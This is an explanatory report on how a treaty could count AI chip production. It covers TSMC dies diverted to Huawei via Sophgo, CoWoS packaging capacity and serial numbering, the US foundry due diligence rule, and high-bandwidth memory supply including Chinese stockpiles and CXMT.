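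The scheme came to light in October 2024, when the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC then stopped shipping to Sophgo, according to Claims Journal (2025). In November, Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department had ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain advanced chips used for AI. The United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, according to Verdict. That month it also introduced a rule that requires foundries and packagers to presume that advanced chips are restricted unless a trusted party vouches for them.

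#### How many dies Huawei received

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies. Patel and colleagues estimated more than 2.9 million, and TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe over Chips* (2025) cites an analysts' estimate of nearly 3 million. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because "more than 2 million" is a minimum.

The amount Huawei spent on wafers doesn't determine how many good dies it received. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo. At an assumed $10,000 per wafer, that would pay for 50,000 wafers, with room for 4 million dies. TSMC would then have delivered 2 million good dies at a yield of 50%, or 2.9 million at a yield of about 72%. Both yields are plausible for a mature process, so working out the number of good dies would require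 test records as well as invoices.

#### The penalty

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. US law allows fines of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, so the reported penalty fits SemiAnalysis' estimate that the transactions were worth $500 million. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sometimes imposes the maximum. BIS (2026) announced a penalty of $252 million against the toolmaker Applied Materials for illegal shipments worth about $126 million. But it fined Seagate only $300 million in 2023 for selling Huawei hard drives worth more than $1.1 billion.

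Notebookcheck wrote in 2025 that TSMC had been fined $1 billion. That appears to be wrong, because the House committee's chairman still called the penalty "potential" in August 2026.

#### Later teardowns

TechInsights then examined the newer 910C and announced in August 2025 that it had finished its first analyses. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights found dies made by TSMC in multiple samples. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that this was the same die TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that TSMC had since stopped making and selling it.

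TSMC's explanation is consistent with a stockpile. Patel and colleagues write that these dies kept Ascend production going through 2024 and 2025. They estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 accelerators in 2025, 653,000 of them 910Cs, so the year's shipments would contain about 1.46 million computing dies. SMIC made some of them, but an inspector who counted only the dies made in 2025 would have missed those that came from storage. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stock to last up to nine more months.

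They also believe that Huawei still uses shell companies to get other chips from TSMC, including networking switches and data-centre processors made at 5 nm. A report by the House Select Committee on China also lists shell companies among the ways Chinese firms evade foundries' checks. Neither claim shows that TSMC has made any more Ascend dies.

#### Consequences for a die count

A count could have included Sophgo's dies despite the false name, because TSMC had the layout of every die it printed and an inspector could have recognised these as AI dies. The false name would matter more if the treaty gave each country its own quota, because a front company in a third country could cause the dies to be counted against the wrong country's quota.

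Tracking the dies after they leave the fab is much harder. An Ascend die weighs little more than a gram at full wafer thickness. The silicon in all 2.9 million would weigh about 3.5 tonnes and fill 1.5 cubic metres, so the dies would fit in a small warehouse even in protective trays. Stored dies need no power and give off no heat, and the Huawei case shows that they remain usable for at least a year or two. Satellites that can find a fab or a large data centre would not detect them.

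Any country could therefore enter a treaty holding dies it hadn't declared. TechInsights discovered Huawei's by obtaining a finished accelerator and taking it apart. If a government kept all its accelerators in its own data centres, outsiders would have none to examine.

Hidden dies can't compute until someone packages them with memory, which Huawei had also stockpiled. CSIS's industry sources said that only about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. At that rate, 2 million dies would make about 750,000 accelerators, and 2.9 million would make about 1.1 million. Huawei would have to send all the dies through a packaging plant, where inspectors would have another chance to count them.

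## Counting advanced packages

Nearly all high-end AI accelerators go through TSMC's CoWoS process, according to Epoch AI. Each main step of the process gives a different count.

The interposer comes first, and every accelerator design needs its own because the wiring depends on the number, size and position of the logic dies and HBM stacks (Tom's Hardware, *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*). An inspector could tell from the layout which accelerator an interposer was for and how many memory stacks it would hold. But a count of interposers would include any that broke or that the plant never used.

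A log from the bonding machines would show how many logic dies and HBM stacks the plant placed on interposers. The plant then mounts each assembly on its substrate and tests it electrically.

The final test is the best place to count, because a package that passes is a finished accelerator. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, Nvidia's previous generation, and that its successor Rubin could take up to seven times as long. Slow testing would help inspectors, because it limits how many packages each machine can test. They could compare the reported total with the number of machines at the plant.

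### CoWoS-S and CoWoS-L

Of the several versions of CoWoS, two matter most for AI. One of them, CoWoS-S, uses a single piece of silicon as the interposer. If the interposer is too large to print in one exposure, TSMC has to stitch several exposures together.

CoWoS-L avoids most of this stitching. Its interposer is mainly moulded resin and copper wiring, with small silicon bridges embedded where the wiring must be densest, such as between two logic dies. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's Hopper chips, Google's TPUs, AMD's accelerators and Amazon's Trainium use CoWoS-S, and CoWoS-L arrived with Blackwell. Epoch AI assumes prices of $12,000 per wafer for CoWoS-S and $17,000 for CoWoS-L.

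An inspector's count of silicon interposers would include TPUs but miss Blackwell chips, whose interposers contain only small pieces of silicon.

### From packaging wafers to finished packages

Published figures for CoWoS are in wafers, each of which carries several interposers. Epoch AI estimates the size of an interposer from the dies and memory on it, allowing 11 × 11 mm for each HBM stack, and then works out how many fit on a 300 mm wafer. The number of finished accelerators is:

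good packages = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

For Nvidia's B300, which has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, a rough calculation assumes that each die is as large as the lithography machine allows, 26 × 33 mm:

- two dies side by side: 52 × 33 mm
- with a row of four HBM stacks above and another below: 52 × 55 mm
- with 2 mm added each way for gaps and edges: 54 × 57 mm, or about 3,080 mm²

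Only 16 whole interposers fit on the wafer, in rows of three, five, five and three. Dividing the wafer's usable area by 3,080 mm² gives 22, but interposers this large leave much of the rim unused. The standard formula for dies per wafer gives about 10 because it is unreliable for such large rectangles. An inspector should use the actual layout.

Some packages then fail. Epoch AI estimates the yield of CoWoS-S at 95% to 99%. The yield of CoWoS-L started lower. A mask change had fixed the main problem by late 2024, but Epoch AI still assumes a lower yield than for CoWoS-S. If, for example, the yield were 90%, each wafer would give 14.4 good B300s, and 10,000 wafers would give 144,000.

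The same wafers would make more of an older chip. Nvidia's H200 has one logic die and six HBM stacks, so by the same method its interposer would measure about 50 × 35 mm, and 28 would fit on a wafer. A cap of 10,000 packaging wafers would therefore allow 280,000 H200s or 160,000 B300s before losses.

### What outsiders know about TSMC's capacity

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity. Analysts piece it together from sources in the supply chain, and Epoch AI uses these estimates for the end of each year:

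| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 90,000–110,000 |

Two reports from October 2026 differ by more than these ranges suggest. Tom's Hardware, relaying industry estimates cited by TrendForce, gives a capacity of over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. Asianet Newsable (2026), relaying Taiwan's *China Times*, gives more than 130,000 "units" a month in 2026 and 200,000 in 2027. The second report is 23% higher for 2026 but 12% lower for 2027, so it implies that TSMC's capacity will grow by about half in a year, while the first implies that it will more than double.

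The reports may be measuring different things. One figure could be the average for the year and the other the year-end level, or one could include work that TSMC passes to partners. "Units" may also mean something other than wafers.

If both do mean wafers, the gap of 24,000 a month equals about 4.1 million B300s a year, at 14.4 per wafer. If a treaty meant to freeze capacity at its existing level set the limit at 130,000 and the true figure was 106,000, TSMC could expand by 23% without breaking it. If the limit was 106,000 and the true figure was 130,000, TSMC would have to shut down nearly a fifth of its lines. Taiwan would have a reason to argue for the higher number, and nobody could settle the matter from published sources, so the parties would need the plants' own records before they agreed on a limit.

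When capacity is growing quickly, multiplying even an accurate year-end monthly figure by twelve overstates the year's total. The midpoint of Epoch AI's ranges rises from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2026. If growth is steady, the total for 2026 would be about 1.02 million wafers. Twelve times the year-end rate is 1.2 million, which is 18% too high.

Estimates of how many wafers each chip designer uses sometimes agree more closely. For Nvidia in 2024, Epoch AI estimates 187,000 wafers and the bank JP Morgan estimates 192,000. For Google's TPUs in 2025, Epoch AI estimates 81,000 and JP Morgan 96,000. JP Morgan attributes the TPU wafers to Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, so its figure may include chips for Broadcom's other customers.

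### Who else can package an AI chip

TSMC dominates this step, but it has more potential rivals here than in leading-edge wafers. ASE of Taiwan, which owns the packager SPIL, and Amkor of the United States are outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs), which package and test chips that other firms make. Samsung makes logic dies and HBM and packages them, so it could finish an accelerator without buying a major part from another firm. Inspectors would then have fewer shipments between firms to check.

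Intel's alternative is EMIB (Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge), which sets small silicon bridges into the substrate and needs no interposer. C.C. Wei addressed the competition from EMIB at TSMC's July earnings conference (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

Customers have had a reason to look beyond TSMC for packaging since the shortage of 2024 and 2025. Counterpoint Research, cited in Asianet Newsable's *TSMC Taps GlobalFoundries In $2B AI Chip Deal*, estimated that CoWoS supply could fall short of demand by about 20% in 2026 and 10% in 2027. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, reported in July that the shortages facing Nvidia and other AI chipmakers were pushing demand to other foundries and to assembly and test firms.

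TSMC has contracted Amkor to provide CoWoS-compatible packaging in the United States from 2028, a year before TSMC's own packaging plant in Arizona is due to open, according to The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries lands $2B TSMC interposer deal in New York*.

China has its own chip-packaging firms. TSMC cannot legally supply Huawei, so other firms must package Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Estimates of CoWoS capacity don't cover the Chinese packagers' plants. A treaty that counted only TSMC's packages would include most of the world's accelerators but very few of Huawei's.

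### The GlobalFoundries agreement

On 8 October 2026, GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, announced that it would make silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS packaging at its fab in Malta, New York. The agreement is worth $2 billion over five years, and volume production should begin in the first half of 2028. CNA's *GlobalFoundries to make key AI chip component for TSMC* reports that GlobalFoundries expects Malta to be the first American source of these interposers.

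GlobalFoundries will make interposers as a subcontractor, following the designs of TSMC's customers. Tom's Hardware notes that the agreement doesn't cover the later steps of bonding, mounting and testing. TSMC can use the interposers in Taiwan or Arizona, according to Hardwareluxx's *GlobalFoundries fertigt für TSMC zukünftig Silicon Interposer*.

The two companies haven't said how many wafers the agreement covers, but its average value of $400 million a year allows a rough estimate. Epoch AI's price of $12,000 per CoWoS-S wafer covers the whole process, so the interposer alone must cost less. If the interposer accounts for a quarter to half of that price, GlobalFoundries would make about 5,600 to 11,000 wafers a month, or 2% to 5% of TSMC's reported target for 2027.

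That is a small share, but it complicates a count of packaging wafers. An inspector who counted interposer wafers at TSMC's plants would miss those from Malta, New York. Inspectors who counted both in Malta and at the packaging line might count the same wafer twice. Finished packages are easier to count because each one goes through its final test at the end of the process, wherever its interposer came from.

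### Could a country hide a packaging plant?

A packaging plant is probably easier to hide than a fab, though a commercial one is still large. Hardwareluxx reports that Amkor plans to invest up to $12 billion in its plant next to TSMC's fab in Arizona. A secret plant could be much smaller. A line that processed 1,000 wafers a month, less than 1% of TSMC's reported capacity for 2026, could package about 170,000 B300s a year.

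The technical barriers are lower too. An interposer has no transistors and its wires are hundreds of nanometres wide, so making one doesn't require extreme ultraviolet lithography. GlobalFoundries stopped developing leading-edge processes years ago but can still make interposers. Packaging also has no equivalent of ASML, since several companies sell the bonders, grinders and testers that a plant needs.

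Inspectors could still track some of the equipment, and American export controls give them a starting point. The controls already cover certain machines that etch the deep vertical holes through an interposer or a memory die, as well as software for designing a package and its dies together. But Intel's original version of EMIB doesn't need the holes. A new secret plant would also have to wait for chipmaking equipment, which Tom's Hardware reports now takes as long as eight months to arrive, up from three to six months.

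Packaging experience is harder to acquire. The packaging yield of about 75% that CSIS reported for Huawei's 910C is far below TSMC's 95% or more for CoWoS-S, though a government that needs chips quickly might accept the lower yield.

The main obstacle to cheating with a hidden packaging plant is that the plant makes neither logic dies nor HBM. The country would have to divert both from declared factories or take them from a stockpile. A hidden plant could therefore help only a country with undeclared supplies of both, such as the stockpiles Huawei had.

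### Packages that a definition could miss

To keep EMIB and other substitutes for CoWoS in the count, the parties could define the package by what it contains, such as a logic die and stacked memory joined by an interposer or a silicon bridge. The Vanguard USA, citing The Register, says basically every chip with HBM uses one or the other. The definition shouldn't mention wafers, because the industry is also developing ways to build packages on rectangular panels.

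Larger packages are a bigger problem. If a treaty had capped the number of packages when Nvidia was making H200s, Nvidia could have moved to the B300 and doubled the number of logic dies without making more packages. Under a cap on packaging wafers, the same move would have added only 14%, because by the estimates above a wafer holds 28 logic dies when it carries H200s and 32 when it carries B300s.

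The parties could also record what is inside each package and limit the total die area or the number of memory stacks. Some accelerators have no HBM and need no advanced packaging, so a count of advanced packages would miss them however the parties defined a package.

### One object to test and number

The case for counting packages is that packaging is the first step that joins logic and memory into one object. Before then, an inspector has to infer what the parts will become, because a logic die might go into any one of several products and a memory stack could go to any chip designer. A finished package has a known number of dies and stacks, and an inspector can switch it on and measure how fast it calculates.

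The package is also a good object to number. The packager could burn a serial number into fuses on the logic die, print the same number on the lid, and record which wafer each die came from and which memory stacks sit beside it. An inspector at a data centre could then read the numbers from the accelerators and compare them with the packager's list. A missing number would point to an undeclared plant, and a duplicate to a forgery. Someone could grind off the printed number, but changing the one in the fuses would be much harder.

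The high yield of packaging also makes diversion harder to hide. A fab can blame many missing dies on defects, but a CoWoS-S line that reported a yield of 80% would look suspicious. A plant that achieved 90% on CoWoS-L but reported 85% could still divert 8,000 B300s a month from a line processing 10,000 wafers, so inspectors would need to check the rejects, as with dies.

Package counts also track AI chip production more closely than counts of leading-edge wafers do. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of accelerators used about 87% of CoWoS capacity in 2025 and about 10% of leading-edge wafers. The link may weaken, because makers of server processors now compete for the same packaging lines. A count of finished packages could exclude those processors, but a limit on packaging wafers would have to include them or rely on someone to identify the wafers used for AI.

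### The American rule on packagers

The United States already relies on packagers to help identify AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), known as the foundry due diligence rule, took effect on 16 January 2025. It is meant to stop foundries from unknowingly making restricted chips for customers who lie about them, as happened with Sophgo and Huawei.

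The rule explains why a check at the foundry isn't enough. A customer could order dies that each fall just below a limit and then hire another firm to combine them into a package that exceeds it. A foundry's contracts may also forbid it to examine a customer's design file, and a chip's performance can be hard to work out even with the file.

The rule therefore starts from suspicion. It covers any logic chip made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in modern processes. When a foundry or packager exports such a chip, it must presume that the chip is a restricted data-centre processor. It can overcome the presumption in three ways:

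- An approved or authorised chip designer states the chip's performance, and the figures fall below the export limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and a group of countries that includes China, and attests that the finished package has few enough transistors.
- An approved packager makes the same attestation.

The limit on transistors depends on whether the package contains HBM and when the export takes place:

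| Year of export | With HBM | Without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | below 30 billion | below 30 billion |
| 2027 | below 30 billion | below 35 billion |
| 2028 | below 30 billion | below 30 billion, read literally |
| 2029 onwards | below 30 billion | below 40 billion |

The rule applies the limit of 35 billion to exports completed "in 2027" and the limit of 40 billion to those completed in 2029 or later. It sets no separate limit for 2028, which looks like a drafting error.

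The foundry or packager estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, a 100 mm² phone processor would have 10 billion transistors and pass, while an 814 mm² die, the size of the H100's, would have 81 billion and fail. Eight 115 mm² dies, like those in AMD's MI300X, would have 11.5 billion each and pass separately. Together they would have 92 billion, but only someone who sees the finished package can add them up. The method tends to overstate the count, so in close cases the rule also allows an estimate from the layout file.

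The previous warning sign was a package with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security lowered the transistor threshold after concluding that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limits.

The rule's first list of approved packagers has 24 companies, including TSMC, Intel, Samsung, ASE, Amkor and GlobalFoundries. Many of them don't package leading AI accelerators, but the list shows that many more firms package chips than make leading-edge wafers. Packagers headquartered in China cannot join the list because the bureau thinks they could be pressured to give false information. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* says that TSMC had reportedly stopped shipping orders to packaging plants in China, even those owned by approved companies.

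As a model for a treaty, the rule has a large gap because it classifies chips but doesn't count most of them. Foundries have to report quarterly sales quantities only for authorised designers, a category for firms that are based in friendly countries but that the government hasn't yet fully vetted. Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon were on the approved list from the start, so the reports leave out most of the world's accelerators. The rule also relies on approved packagers to report truthfully, with no inspectors stationed in their plants.

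The rule was still in effect in the middle of 2026 (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*, 2026), although the government was no longer enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of controls from the same month as this rule. In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) amended the rule to postpone the deadline for designers to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026.

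A later rule, effective from 19 November 2026, rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and tightened controls on foundries and packagers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that both now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that the rule changes some of the presumptions they must make. The transistor limits above come from the January 2025 text, and the November rule may have changed when a packager's statement is enough.

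## Counting high-bandwidth memory

Almost every large AI accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory, and three companies make nearly all of it. Inspectors could count the memory before it reaches a packaging plant, which would give them an upper limit on how many accelerators the plant could finish.

Accelerators need HBM because they calculate much faster than ordinary memory can supply them with data. The amount of data that memory delivers per second is its bandwidth. An ordinary DRAM chip has at most a few dozen data connections, whereas a stack of HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's B300, has 1,024. Each connection can carry up to 9.6 billion bits a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. There are eight bits in a byte, so one stack can deliver:

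1,024 × 9.6 ÷ 8 ≈ 1,229 gigabytes per second

So many connections are practical only over a few millimetres, so the memory has to sit beside the processor in an advanced package.

### How makers build a stack

An HBM3E stack contains eight or twelve DRAM dies, so it holds 24 or 36 GB if each die holds 3 GB. Copper-filled holes through the dies, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), carry data to the base die, which also has circuits for testing the stack.

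Several things make HBM harder to produce than ordinary DRAM. The holes through each die take up space that could otherwise store data. The maker grinds the dies so thin that they can bend or crack. Thousands of tiny connections have to line up between each die and the next. The lower dies also have to lose their heat through the ones above.

The losses also multiply. Makers test the dies before stacking them, but stacking can damage a good die, and one failed layer usually ruins the whole stack. If each layer succeeds with probability *p*, a stack of *n* layers works with probability *p*ⁿ:

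| Success per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |

This is a simplification, because makers can repair some faults with spare circuits. Inspectors should count stacks after the final test and, as with dies, check what happens to the stacks that fail.

### Stacks, gigabytes and bandwidth

The stack is the easiest unit to count. It is a separate product with its own test result, and the packaging plant can confirm how many arrive. But stacks differ a lot from one generation to the next:

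| Stack | Capacity | Maximum bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| HBM2E, 8 dies | 16 GB | about 460 GB/s |
| HBM3E, 8 dies | 24 GB | 1,229 GB/s |
| HBM3E, 12 dies | 36 GB | 1,229 GB/s |
| HBM4E, Samsung's new design | 48 GB | about 4,350 GB/s |

The last row comes from UA.News' *Huawei plans AI memory with 4,096-bit interface*, which gives the capacity and a speed of 17 billion bits a second per connection. The bandwidth figure assumes 2,048 connections, as in HBM4. If a treaty capped the number of stacks, switching from 24 GB HBM3E to this design would allow twice the capacity and 3.5 times the bandwidth under the same cap.

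A cap on gigabytes would stop the growth in capacity but would favour short stacks. Under a limit of one million gigabytes, a maker could produce about 41,700 HBM3E stacks with eight dies or 27,800 with twelve. Both kinds have the same bandwidth per stack, so the short stacks would deliver 50% more total bandwidth.

Huawei's accelerators show how little a count of gigabytes can reveal. The figures for its 950 series below come from Techzine's *Huawei challenges Nvidia with new AI chip technology*, and the others from unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026):

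| Accelerator | Capacity | Bandwidth | Bandwidth per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 12.5 GB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 27.8 GB/s |
| Ascend 960PR | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s | 12.5 GB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 33.3 GB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 27.8 GB/s |

The 950DT has an eighth more memory than the 950PR but two and a half times the bandwidth. Huawei plans to sell the 960 models in 2027, so their figures are still planned specifications.

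Counting bandwidth would show the difference, but the result depends on how fast the chip designer runs the memory. Nvidia's B300 gets about 1,000 GB/s from each of its eight stacks, although HBM3E can reach 1,229 GB/s. The memory maker and the chip designer could therefore honestly report different totals for the same stacks. Inspectors could avoid this by counting the stacks and recording each model's capacity and maximum rated speed, and the treaty could then limit any of the three.

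### DRAM wafers and dollars

DRAM wafers are a poor unit to count because the same factories also supply phones, PCs and ordinary servers. The number of stacks per wafer is also uncertain. If an HBM die is about 11 × 11 mm, the standard formula gives about 500 dies per wafer, enough for 62 stacks of eight dies or 41 stacks of twelve before any losses. The wafer would produce about 44 eight-die stacks at a combined yield of 70%, but only about 16 at 25%.

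A wafer also produces fewer gigabytes of HBM than of ordinary memory. Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM3E needed about three times as many wafers as DDR5 for the same capacity. If a treaty capped all DRAM wafers, a maker could still produce more HBM by producing less memory for PCs.

Outsiders often measure HBM in dollars because companies report revenue more readily than stack counts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relies on Micron's estimates of the world market, about $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. To estimate the market for a single quarter, Epoch AI divides one company's HBM revenue by that company's market share.

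That second step is sensitive to small errors in Micron's market share. Micron's HBM revenue was nearly $2 billion in the quarter that ended in August 2025. If Micron had 21% of the market, the whole market was worth about $9.5 billion, which is also Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter. If it had 18%, the market was worth $11.1 billion. Epoch AI trusts its annual totals more than its quarterly ones.

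A limit in dollars would also tighten whenever prices rose. The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026) reports that SK Hynix's operating profit rose more than sevenfold in a year, to almost 80% of its revenue. Much of that growth must have come from higher prices, since no memory maker could expand its factories so quickly. Prices also differ between countries. Chinese chipmakers typically pay several times what buyers elsewhere pay for restricted HBM, according to Reuters' sources in The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, so the same stack would use up several times as much of the limit in China as in Taiwan.

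### The American definition

The United States gave HBM a legal definition in December 2024, when it restricted exports to China. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the stack or package in mm²

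If a stack takes up 121 mm², the area Epoch AI allows for one on an interposer, HBM3E at full speed has a bandwidth density of about 10 GB/s per mm², and the older HBM2E has about 3.8. A chip of GDDR7, the fast memory in graphics cards, delivers about 128 GB/s from a 168 mm² package, or less than 0.8 GB/s per mm². The limit therefore falls in a wide gap between HBM and other memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that every HBM stack then in production exceeded it.

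The bureau chose bandwidth density over bandwidth alone because a chip designer could otherwise use more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. The definition covers any DRAM above the density limit, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standards, and includes stacks that have a base die. But once a packager joins the memory to a processor, the limits on processors replace the HBM restriction. A treaty could use the same boundary so that inspectors count each stack only once.

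Huawei's own memory might be close to the limit. The HBM in the 950PR delivers 1,600 GB/s, so its density would exceed the limit of 2 GB/s per mm² only if the memory took up less than 800 mm². Eight stacks of ordinary size would take up 968 mm² and give a density of 1.65, while four would give 3.3. Inspectors would need to measure the memory rather than rely on Huawei's labeling it HBM.

American law already requires some companies to count HBM. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows certain exports of slower stacks, with a memory bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, to packaging plants in China. A packager that is not from the United States or a country the bureau trusts must send the finished packages back to the exporter, which then checks that they contain as many memory units as it sent.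 The exporter must resolve any discrepancy above 1% before it ships more HBM to that customer or packager, and it has 60 days to report a discrepancy it can't explain.

Ordinary packaging failures could exceed that tolerance. Suppose an exporter sends 80,000 stacks for 10,000 accelerators and 3% of the packages fail. The failed packages would contain 2,400 stacks, three times the permitted discrepancy, even if none were stolen. The packager would therefore need to account for its scrap as well as its finished products.

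### Three suppliers

SK Hynix had 50% of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung had 33% and Micron had 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures that Reuters reported in The Standard. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The companies' shares of stacks could be different, since a company that sells older or cheaper memory would have a smaller share of revenue than of stacks.

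HBM production is less concentrated than that of leading-edge wafers, where TSMC alone has about nine-tenths of the capacity. But three companies are few enough for inspectors to monitor, and all of them do their own stacking. South Korea's cooperation would be essential, because its two companies have more than four-fifths of HBM revenue. Micron is American but makes HBM in Asia, so the governments that host its plants would need to admit inspectors too.

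### CXMT's attempt to become the fourth

China's largest DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), already has the factories for a large HBM business. It had 9% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5% a year earlier, according to The Korea Times. Morgan Stanley estimates that CXMT's capacity could reach 500,000 wafers a month by 2028, about 15% of the world total.

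CXMT's progress in HBM has been slower. Telepolis' *Chiny bawią się w obiecanki cacanki. Realnego postępu brak* reported that the company had planned to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026 but had managed only short trial runs. In October, The Standard carried a Reuters report that CXMT intended to start limited production of HBM3E within two months, even though only 20% to 30% of its chips worked. Reuters' sources put SK Hynix's yield at around 70% and said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests.

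A large gap in the yield of finished stacks can come from a smaller gap in the yield of each layer. If both figures describe finished stacks of eight dies, a yield of 25% means that each layer succeeds about 84% of the time, and 70% means about 96%. CXMT could then nearly triple its output by raising the success rate of each layer by 12 percentage points. But "chips" might mean individual dies, in which case its yield for finished stacks would be even lower.

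Chinese accelerator makers can't get enough HBM, so CXMT is producing it even though it loses most of its chips in production. The same could happen under a treaty, so inspectors couldn't assume that a poor process would stay unused.

Whether CXMT becomes a major supplier depends on how many of its wafers it uses for HBM. OhmyNews' *화웨이·딥시크가 정의하는 '차세대 데이터센터'* says CXMT planned to use 20% of its DRAM capacity for HBM in 2026. Patel and colleagues expected that capacity to reach 300,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, so 20% would be 60,000 wafers a month. At 16 good stacks per wafer, they would produce more than 11 million stacks a year. The plan evidently didn't work out, because *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) still found no Chinese company making HBM in volume in late November 2026.

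Chinese production would also involve more sites. Patel and colleagues write that packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are building lines to drill the holes and stack the dies for CXMT. Inspectors who visited only CXMT would see DRAM wafers leave without knowing how many became working HBM.

### Huawei's unnamed supplier

Huawei uses its own names for the memory in its newest accelerators, HiBL 1.0 in the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 in the 950DT, and hasn't revealed who makes either. In September 2026, the 950PR was selling for more than 80,000 yuan, according to Reuters' sources, cited in The Standard, so some factory had already supplied its memory. Downing confirms that in late November Huawei was still shipping HBM without naming its source.

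The memory could come from stored foreign stacks, from an undisclosed Chinese plant, or from a simpler design that a Chinese factory can make more easily. Huawei would have to open its supply records to settle the matter, or inspectors would have to take an accelerator apart, as TechInsights did with the earlier Ascend chips.

Huawei has also designed an HBM stack that could make inspection harder. It will present the design at a chip conference in San Francisco in February 2027, according to unwire.hk's *華為將發表客製化 HBM 論文 數據接腳是 HBM4 標準兩倍* (2026). The stack has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4. Huawei bonds five whole wafers directly together, copper to copper, instead of using TSVs and solder bumps. A treaty that defined HBM by its TSVs would not cover this memory, and inspectors who tracked only the machines that etch holes for TSVs might miss it. The American definition would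 still cover it if it delivered enough bandwidth for its area.

A maker that bonds whole wafers can't leave out the bad dies. If 90% of the dies on each wafer worked and failures were independent, only 59% of the five-layer stacks would contain no bad dies, even with perfect bonding. Huawei hasn't published its yield or a date for mass production. Its next flagship, the 960DT, will reportedly still use a considerable amount of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to unwire.hk.

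### Hidden stacks and converted factories

Samsung and SK Hynix memory can still appear in Chinese accelerators partly because China stockpiled it. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 11.4 million stacks, 7 million of them between 2 December 2024, when the American controls were announced, and 31 December, when enforcement began. They put the total from all sources at 13 million, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs with eight stacks each. Some HBM also reached China after the controls took effect.

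SemiAnalysis's estimate is hard to verify, but the rush is plausible. At an assumed 16 GB per stack and $10 per gigabyte, 7 million stacks would have cost $1.1 billion, about 15% of Epoch AI's estimate of global spending on HBM in that quarter. Epoch AI's estimate also falls from $7.5 billion to $6.5 billion in the next quarter, as one would expect if buyers had brought their orders forward.

The stockpile seems to have lasted longer than SemiAnalysis expected. In September 2025, it predicted that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of that year, but in November 2026 unwire.hk described the stock as still shrinking. China may have started with more than 13 million stacks, used them more slowly, or received more later. As with dies, the parties to a treaty would have little basis for checking each country's declared stock.

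Like dies, stacks are easy to store, since each is about the size of a fingernail and less than a millimetre thick. All 13 million would weigh roughly 2.6 tonnes and take up just over a cubic metre, or somewhat more in protective trays. The American controls gave buyers four weeks' warning on top of months of press reports. Negotiators could reduce the incentive to stockpile by applying a limit from the day they announce it.

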